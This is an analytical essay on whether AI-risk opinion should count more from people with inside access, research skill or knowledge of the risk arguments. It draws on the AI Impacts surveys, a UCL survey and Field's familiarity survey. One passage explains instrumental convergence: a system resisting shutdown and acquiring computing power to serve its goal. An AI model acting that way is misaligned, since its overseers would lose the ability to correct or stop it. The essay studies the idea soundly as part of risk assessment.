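# Should expert opinion on AI risk be weighted by technical familiarity with frontier systems?

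## What weighting opinion by familiarity would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harms ranging from bad medical advice to, in the view of some researchers, human extinction. Existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, has no past cases to count. Governments assessing it must therefore rely on people's judgement, which depends heavily on whom they ask. One proposal is to give extra weight to people with technical familiarity, meaning knowledge of AI systems from building, testing or closely studying them. The most relevant systems are frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

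Suppose a policymaker asks for a probability in the autumn of 2026. She might first hear from an insider, a current or recent employee of a company that develops frontier systems. Evan Hubinger works at one such company, Anthropic, on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. A machine-learning professor could tell her almost anything. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates 99 percent. Both are professors, and LeCun also worked for years at Meta, so even the labels overlap. She might then turn to a superforecaster, a person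 with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, usually about politics and world events. That would not settle the matter either. In one tournament superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report. (Language models drafted most of that review, which comes from the research organisation RAND; human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

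These people are answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while the figures Field cites are for existential catastrophe with no stated date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to such numbers altogether. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to speak in "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express. He now holds that the risk is very low if companies and governments choose well and much higher if they choose badly. Two experts who agree about the technology could therefore give different overall probabilities because they expect companies and governments to choose differently. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, with equal or unequal weights. Asking how much each answer should count makes sense only when the answers address the same question under the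 same assumptions.

### Three kinds of technical familiarity

"Familiarity" covers at least three things, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Inside access means having private information from working at a company that develops frontier systems. Sarma and colleagues give examples of company-owned information that bears on how much AI already speeds up AI research: internal productivity metrics, logs of code changes, and analyses of the research pipeline. A lawyer who reads internal incident reports at such a company has inside access even if she has never trained a model or read a paper on AI risk.

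Research skill is competence in machine learning, whether or not the person works on frontier systems. A university professor who designs training algorithms may be highly skilled but have no access to any AI company's internal work.

Someone who knows the risk arguments is familiar with the concepts and literature on how advanced AI could cause catastrophe. A philosopher can learn these by reading, without inside access or the ability to build AI systems.

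A skilled machine-learning researcher may never have considered the arguments about AI risk on which a policymaker wants an opinion. Field surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. About 63 percent of respondents, and 70 percent of the academics, had never heard of it or had heard only the name. No respondent was that unfamiliar with "machine learning algorithms." The safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder machine-learning concepts. The survey is enough to show that such gaps exist, but its percentages are a poor guide to the whole field,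 because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers numbered about ten, mostly from a single fellowship.

In the sociology of science, Collins and Evans (2002) make a related distinction in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* between contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science of a field, and interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field competently with the people who work in it. They drew it from reflecting on their own fieldwork among scientists. An *American Scientist* review of their later book presents Collins himself as the model case of interactional expertise, because his long study of physicists who search for gravitational waves lets him talk about the subject in a way that passes for expertise, though he cannot perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

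An engineer who trains frontier models has contributory expertise in training them, while a government evaluator or a well-read forecaster may have only interactional expertise. Whether that is enough depends on the task, and judging risk partly requires understanding what several kinds of specialist know. In Collins and Evans's main example, fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill pastures in Cumbria, England, and government scientists had to decide how to limit the damage. The local farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. Drawing on a study by Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists' own. Combining the two bodies of knowledge required only one side to have enough interactional expertise to absorb what the other knew. The scientists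 were reluctant to listen, and either lacked that expertise or did not use it.

AI risk has the same structure, though the roles are less settled. Estimating the danger from a model that might help someone with a pathogen takes both a developer, who knows how the model responds to such requests, and a virologist, who knows which of the remaining steps defeat most people who try. Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no more special authority than other citizens when they speak outside their specialism. This applies as much to a frontier engineer who predicts how governments will behave in a crisis as to a professor of computer vision who makes claims about bioweapons. But before anyone can ask who is an expert within a field, someone must decide which fields are relevant, and Collins and Evans say they have almost nothing to offer on that choice. Much of the dispute over catastrophe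 from AI is about which fields are relevant.

### Four questions, three of them scorable

A statement such as "AI is dangerous" combines several judgements, and there is no reason to expect familiarity to help equally with all of them.

| Question | What could score an answer | Knowledge most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do now? | Tests, trials and observed use | Inside access, above all to unreleased models; research skill |
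| How fast will they improve? | Dated forecasts of test results and other milestones | Inside access over months; over years it is less clear |
| What harm follows, and do safeguards hold? | Incidents, deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, controlled trials | Research skill combined with knowledge of the domain where the harm would occur |
| How likely is a catastrophe over decades? | Nothing available today | Knowledge of the risk arguments, along with history, politics and forecasting skill, in disputed proportions |

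Confusing these questions can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

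Even when forecasts can be scored, the scoring is imperfect. A high test score may overstate what a system can do, because test questions sometimes appear in training data and developers can tune a system to a particular test. Still, anyone can check a forecast of a test result on a known date. Forecasts of catastrophe over decades can't be checked in time to be useful, and if the catastrophe occurs, there may be nobody left to check them. Any comparison of insiders with outsiders therefore has to use a proxy, a similar question whose answer can be known in time, and a separate argument is needed to show that accuracy on the proxy carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

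Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are a tempting proxy because people have been making them for so long. In an analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions and found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This counts against weighting opinion by technical familiarity, but only weakly, because most of the old predictions were informal, their targets were vague, and nobody making them had seen anything like today's frontier systems.

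### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A policymaker who cannot judge the technical dispute herself can still assess the experts in it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of this literature, grants that having a novice settle the issue herself is extremely unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The standard list of what to look for comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose *Experts* (2001) describes five sources of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who contradict each other.

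Goldman begins with the arguments the experts give. Many of their premises will be what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. She can still notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of superior knowledge. He warns that polish and quickness are poor signs, because people can learn them without knowing the subject. The method has a particular weakness on AI risk, because an insider may rest part of the case on unpublished results that rival experts cannot examine either. An argument may then go unanswered only because no one outside the company has the material to answer it.

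Agreement from other experts comes next. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and it is natural to count the names. Goldman shows when counting fails. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that expert X believes it. The novice should multiply her odds on H by

P(X believes H, given H) / P(X believes H, given not-H).

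If a second expert, Y, also believes H, she should multiply again, this time by

P(Y believes H, given H and X's belief) / P(Y believes H, given not-H and X's belief).

If X is three times as likely to believe in a danger when it is real as when it is imaginary, a novice who starts at even odds should move to 75 percent on learning that X believes in it. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, she should move to 90 percent. But if Y would have followed X just as readily had the danger been imaginary, Y's agreement adds no evidence, and she should stay at 75 percent however many more people like Y agree. Colleagues who read the same internal documents and essays may be close to following one another in this way, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives that can lead to correlated errors. Coady,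 in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general and considers one of the assumptions in the formal proof illegitimate. The arithmetic is sound for a follower who copies blindly, but real researchers may not, and a person who chooses carefully whom to believe adds some information by that choice.

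Third parties can also appraise the experts, most often by their degrees, posts and prizes, but these are poor guides here. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger. Besides, the award recognises research skill, and no comparable body certifies anyone as a good judge of existential risk.

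Evidence about interests and biases is usually easier to get. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Staff of AI companies often own shares in them, which gives them a motive to play down danger. They also have a motive to exaggerate it, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Amodei himself has accused the industry of having lied about the risks "for too long", in the words of the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). A warning deserves more credit when it goes against the speaker's own interests. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, he was not protecting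 a salary. This is evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether he is right.

A bias shared by a whole group is harder for a novice to detect. One example is a selection effect, which arises when people join a group because of the belief being measured. People who think AI might destroy the world are more likely than others to take a job trying to prevent it, and people who think the idea absurd are unlikely to spend years reading about it. A survey of people who work on AI risk or know its literature will therefore partly measure beliefs they already held when they started.

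Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use them because some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2001, few people could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Claims about what AI systems will do within a year or two become checkable in the same way. There is no such record yet for claims about catastrophe over decades, so nobody can yet demonstrate expertise on existential risk in Goldman's strong sense, which requires holding a large body of true answers to a field's main questions. Many people are experts in his weak sense, which requires only knowing the evidence and what others have made of it.

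### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome can't show whether a 70 percent forecast was right or wrong, so judging a forecaster's track record requires a way to score probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about seven in ten of the events given a 70 percent chance should happen. The Brier score measures overall accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

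Suppose Anna and Ben forecast ten questions about AI progress, seven of which turn out "yes". Anna says 70 percent every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 percent. Ben says 90 percent for the seven events that happen and 20 percent for the three that do not. His calibration is slightly off, because everything he rated at 90 percent came true, but he scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.019 because he can tell the cases apart, which Anna cannot do. Insiders and superforecasters could differ in the same way. Private information should help a person tell cases apart, while practice at forecasting should help with calibration, and a good score requires both.

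Waiting would not settle the disagreement about catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the probability of extinction within ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and ten years pass safely. The first had given that outcome a probability of 90 percent and the second 99.9 percent, a ratio of only 1.11 in the second expert's favour. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two should end at about 53 to 47 in favour of the second, even though their estimates of the danger differed a hundredfold.

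### The case for extra insider weight, and the case against

The case for extra weight starts from the fact that a forecast of catastrophe depends on answers to the other three questions, so an error about what systems can already do will affect every judgement that builds on it. Insiders see models before release, as well as failures that may never become public. When progress is fast, an outsider who relies on published results is judging an older generation of systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to estimate the size of this advantage. The advantage would matter most in a scenario that worries many of the researchers concerned, in which AI systems take over much of AI research and capabilities leap forward inside a company before outsiders can observe the change. Only people with inside access could then give a warning, and a rule that weighted all opinions equally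 would weaken that warning when it was most needed.

However, access mainly helps in judging present capabilities and near-term progress. The odds of catastrophe also depend on what attackers, companies and governments do over many years, and a machine-learning engineer has no special information about that. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If the private evidence settled the matter, they should converge, so something else must divide them, perhaps their general assumptions about how technology and institutions behave. An outsider may be as good a judge of those. Much inside information can also be shared. Once a company publishes a result or lets outside evaluators examine its models, a competent outsider can weigh that evidence directly.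 Giving extra weight to the insider's conclusion as well would count the same evidence twice, and would bring in whatever stakes and selection effects shaped that conclusion.

Both cases assume that someone could measure how much an insider's knowledge is worth relative to a forecaster's skill. For predictions about AGI, Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one against the other, which counts equally against giving fixed extra weight to insiders or to superforecasters.

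## Surveys of AI researchers: do those who know more worry more?

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how dangerous AI could become. A few also recorded how much respondents knew about the subject or had thought about it, which allows a comparison within one profession. If concern rises with knowledge, worried researchers can argue that their colleagues haven't read enough about the risks, and if it falls, the less worried can argue that the others don't understand the technology. The surveys measure what researchers believe, not whether they are right. Measuring accuracy requires forecasts whose outcomes are now known, such as some of those from a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

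### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 her team looked for contact details for recent authors at five leading conferences and one journal, and wrote to everyone they found, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 replied, or about 15 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tried to avoid drawing only people who already cared about the danger by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying respondents, typically $50.

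The team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the main question to see whether wording mattered. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version covered only cases in which humans had failed to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. Everyone also estimated the probability of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction given as the example.

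According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, the median answer to the general version was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

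One of the narrower versions received a median of 10 percent, twice the figure for the general version. The two medians are inconsistent, because every catastrophe that fits the narrower version also fits the general one. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, but wording that should have lowered the group's estimate doubled it. The difference between 5 and 10 percent therefore means little.

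AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and released it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the survey in detail. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. A Czech article from SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same figures, rounded. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

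| Round | Respondents | Venues sampled | Median chance of an extinction-like outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 5% on two questions, 10% on one | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% on three questions, 10% on one | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figure for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, so the figures in this column do not all come from identical questions.

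The median answer doubled from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, but this is weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent once half the respondents say 10 or more. The response rate also fell, from 15 to 10 percent, and a modest change in who replied could have had the same effect.

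Wording mattered even more in the last column, which covers a question closer to the respondents' own work. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024 the respondents gave it an even chance by 2042. When the survey team asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the team is unsure why the two dates are 56 years apart. Evidently, the phrasing of a question affects even skilled researchers' answers about their own field.

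These surveys also provide little evidence about insiders' views. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, according to the paper reporting it, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. The answers also predate the systems released in 2025 and 2026.

### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five answers ranged from "very little" (could not remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (had a particular interest in it), which only 10.3 percent chose. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as in the whole sample. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great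 deal" gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

Among researchers who publish at these venues, then, those who have thought more about the subject worry at most a little more. But how much someone has thought about the subject is an imperfect measure of how much they know. A researcher may have thought hard about smarter-than-human machines, decided early that the idea was silly, and never read a paper on it.

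There are at least two possible reasons why people who have barely considered a catastrophe give the same 5 percent as people who have considered it at length. Perhaps anyone who works on machine learning can see that the danger is real, or perhaps 5 percent is simply what people write when asked about an unlikely event they don't want to rule out. AI Impacts cites an experiment that supports the second explanation. Karger and colleagues (2023) showed one group of people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than other respondents did.

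Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 percent would enter 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents gave 10 percent or far more, which is hard to explain as a confused attempt to write a tiny number. She adds that the lightning result is extreme, that she knows of only one such finding, and that it is still unclear which way of asking is more accurate. Her first point is persuasive evidence that most respondents did not mean one in a million, but it does not show that they had grounds for choosing 5 percent over 1 percent. Those who could not remember thinking about the subject presumably had very little basis for that choice.

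The team also compared researchers in industry with those in academia, and both groups gave medians of at least 5 percent. "Industry" here covers any company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how inside access to frontier systems affects estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than others and were less likely to reply. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

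### Objections to the wording, the sample and the funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

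Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the sample because it left out the conferences that deal specifically with AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior people answer survey invitations that busy senior people ignore. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival.

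Grace says that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, without claiming that nothing else matters. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. This answers the charge that the survey was only about doom, but it doesn't answer van Erven, because a probability for an outcome with no mechanism attached gives others nothing to check.

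About 95 percent of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey by Grace's team reached the end. Even if the least worried respondents had been the ones to drop out or skip the extinction question, the median would still have been 5 percent. But most of the people invited never began, and the team has only indirect evidence about them. The invitation was vague, and in 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations on it. This made no systematic difference to the response rate, though Grace does not regard it as a careful experiment. The best evidence is the breakdown by prior thought, since people who have hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have replied out of fear. That rules out one distortion, but it doesn't show how many well-informed sceptics declined to take part, as Dietterich did.

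She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents. She adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then put bias back in. Readers can judge the survey's wording without settling her motives, because the wording is public. Its clearest fault, which AI Impacts admits, is that the main question joins extinction to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some of their written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The news headlines that gave AI a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the respondents had said.

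### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024. The team, at University College London, thought that asking researchers for forecasts hid the variety of their views. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between 2020 and early 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. Their analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. Three-quarters said that their job mostly involved AI, and 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations.

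The survey included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Existential risk was at 3.4 percent, but that category is narrow because worries about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values were counted separately, at 4.0 percent. Adding these two categories to those for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment gives at most 12 percent, and less if some answers fell into several of them. Even on this generous count, a large majority of respondents were most worried about something else.

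In one of the two surveys, half of AI researchers see at least a 5 or 10 percent chance of something like the end of humanity. In the other, about one in thirty names existential risk as the main worry. Some of the difference may come from the samples, but the same people could give both results because the surveys asked different questions. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe and is certain to spread misinformation. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent, but all 100 might name misinformation as their greatest worry.

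The open question records only the first concern that comes to mind, so the results leave out any that come second. Asking for a probability of extinction, by contrast, prompts people to consider a risk they might never have raised, and their answers can't show where they would rank it among their other concerns.

Evidence from the AI Impacts survey suggests that the two results are compatible. In 2024, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. When asked about concern, then, these respondents ranked the dangers much as the London respondents did. Both patterns also appeared in a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site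 Cybernews. Most of them thought the main risks came from what people do with AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 30.4 percent also found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

People can sincerely believe in a 10 percent chance of human extinction and still worry more about misinformation. The general question sets no date, and most people worry less about a danger that may be decades away than about one they read about every morning. A sceptic could reply that anyone who believed in such a chance would put extinction first, so the answers to the open question suggest that respondents don't take their own probabilities seriously. The 2024 survey gives this view some support, since 34 percent of respondents said a faster global pace of AI development would make them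 most optimistic, as many as chose a slower one. But some of them may want faster progress because they expect large benefits. A policymaker can conclude from the two surveys that many AI researchers don't dismiss catastrophe and that few of them worry about it day to day.

About half of the London respondents thought that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it was not inevitable, who more often worried about hype. Disagreement about where the technology is heading would explain this gap at least as well as differences in technical understanding. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But the results, like those of the AI Impacts survey, don't separate employees of frontier companies from the rest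 of industry.

O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support a pattern in AI similar to Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", the idea that the people closest to a technology are less sure about it than those one step removed. The evidence for this is thin. Researchers gave a wide range of answers to a question about worries, which shows that they differ from one another but not that each is unsure. The survey also did not rank respondents by how closely they worked with the systems in question.

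### Field's survey: what researchers had heard of

Neither survey tested whether respondents knew the arguments that are supposed to make people worry. Earlier work had asked about familiarity only in broad terms. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated themselves moderately familiar with AI safety on average. The survey defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a respondent could be familiar with it without knowing the case for existential risk.

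Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the conferences that AI Impacts uses. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. He asked his 111 respondents about specific concepts. The machine-learning concepts ranged from machine-learning algorithms in general to Markov random fields, a specialised kind of statistical model. The AI safety concepts were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people supervising them) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

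Instrumental convergence matters most for the argument about catastrophe. Suppose a company gives a capable AI system some harmless goal, such as proving theorems. The system can't prove theorems if someone switches it off, and it can prove more of them with more computers. Staying on and acquiring computers would help with almost any other goal too. A system that plans well enough to notice this might resist its operators, even if it has no malice and nobody designed it to resist. Only 21 percent of Field's respondents said they knew the concept well or fairly well. His paper's abstract describes these people as having "heard of" it, which is too loose, because other respondents had also heard the name or knew a little.

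Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, and their answers fell into two clusters. In the first, which Field calls AI as a controllable tool, people tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. In the second, which he calls AI as an uncontrollable agent, people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. People with the tool view were less familiar with the safety concepts. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

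Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. While 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Respondents can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Some 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced systems, although most respondents did not know the name of the argument for expecting them.

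### How strong is the link?

Field writes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with low concern, but the correlations he reports are much weaker than that. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Its correlation with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent. The largest correlation, −0.30, was with agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

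Chance alone produces weak correlations in small samples. With 111 respondents, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.19 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. These figures probably come from fewer respondents, because the significance values in Field's appendix match a sample of roughly 80, for which the threshold is about 0.22. The correlation of −0.23 is only just significant at that sample size, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.43, a moderate relationship, to about −0.01, practically none. Field's chart of 15 such correlations appears to mark 11 as significant, but at most six meet even the 0.19 threshold.

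A handful of people might account for most of the link. Field gives average ratings for each professional group, and those of the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This gap means that belonging to the safety group correlates at about −0.4 with the belief. Belonging to the group could plausibly also correlate at 0.5 with knowing what instrumental convergence is, since its members came from a safety fellowship. Together, these would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 between knowing the concept and holding the belief, even if knowing it made no difference to concern among the safety researchers or among everyone else. That is nearly all of the −0.23 that Field found.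 Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether any link remains.

In another result from the appendix, however, people who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (a correlation of 0.28). Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.14 with the same statement, too weak to distinguish from chance. I would not rely much on either figure, but in this sample research skill went with somewhat less worry about AGI, while knowledge of the risk arguments went, if anything, with slightly more.

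Markov random fields were more prominent before today's large neural networks, so knowing them may be a better indicator of when someone trained than of how well they understand current systems.

### Does knowledge cause concern, or concern knowledge?

Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Learning the arguments may make people worry, as Field suggests, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. The second explanation, a selection effect, can produce a large gap on its own. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and that reading the safety literature changes no one's mind. If half of the worried researchers and 5 percent of the others read it, 100 of the 140 readers (71 percent) will be worried, compared with 100 of the 860 non-readers (12 percent).

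In the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers, most specialists in the philosophy of religion favour theism, while most philosophers overall favour atheism. The specialists know the arguments about God's existence better than their colleagues do, yet few of those colleagues defer to them. The usual explanation is that religious people are more likely to choose the philosophy of religion. Anyone who accepts this explanation would have to show why a similar one doesn't apply to AI safety specialists before attributing their worry to their expertise.

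Many philosophers of religion acquired their faith in childhood, long before they met the arguments, and churches and families sustained it, whereas few people grow up with a settled view about AI risk. The gap in opinion is also smaller, at least among ordinary AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, those who had thought a great deal about the subject gave answers close to those of people who had hardly thought about it. The comparison with philosophers of religion fits professional safety researchers better, because in Field's sample their views were far from everyone else's and most of them had come through an AI safety fellowship.

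Audiences also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60 percent. The researchers in the 2023 survey had said 5 percent. The speakers can't have caused that difference, because the event had not begun. Self-selection may not be the only cause, because the organisers also changed the question slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked it more than two years later.

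Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI experts may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who thinks advanced AI would be a disaster has a reason not to spend a career building it, and someone who thinks it impossible may choose another subject. Ordinary AI researchers are therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring the bias of safety specialists.

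By Goldman's reasoning, this makes the specialists' agreement weaker evidence for a novice. It does not make the specialists wrong or change how good their arguments are.

To separate the two explanations, someone has to control who learns the arguments. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning his respondents one of four short texts: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. He compared their ratings of the nine statements before and after the reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too short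 to make anyone familiar with a literature.

A better trial would recruit several hundred machine-learning researchers who did not know the literature, and pay them enough that the uninterested would take part too. After recording their views, the organisers would randomly assign half to a course of several weeks on the arguments for existential risk and the best objections to them, and half to an equally demanding course on something else. The first course would include objections because a one-sided course might persuade people of almost anything. The trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If the first group were more worried than the second several months later, learning the arguments would have caused some of the concern. If the groups did not differ, but people who volunteered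 for such courses elsewhere were already worried when they enrolled, selection would be the better explanation.

Where random assignment is impractical, researchers could ask the same people every year what they have read and how worried they are. They could then test whether reading predicts later increases in concern and whether concern predicts later reading. Such a study would be weaker than a randomized trial, since something else, such as a new job or a striking new AI system, could prompt both.

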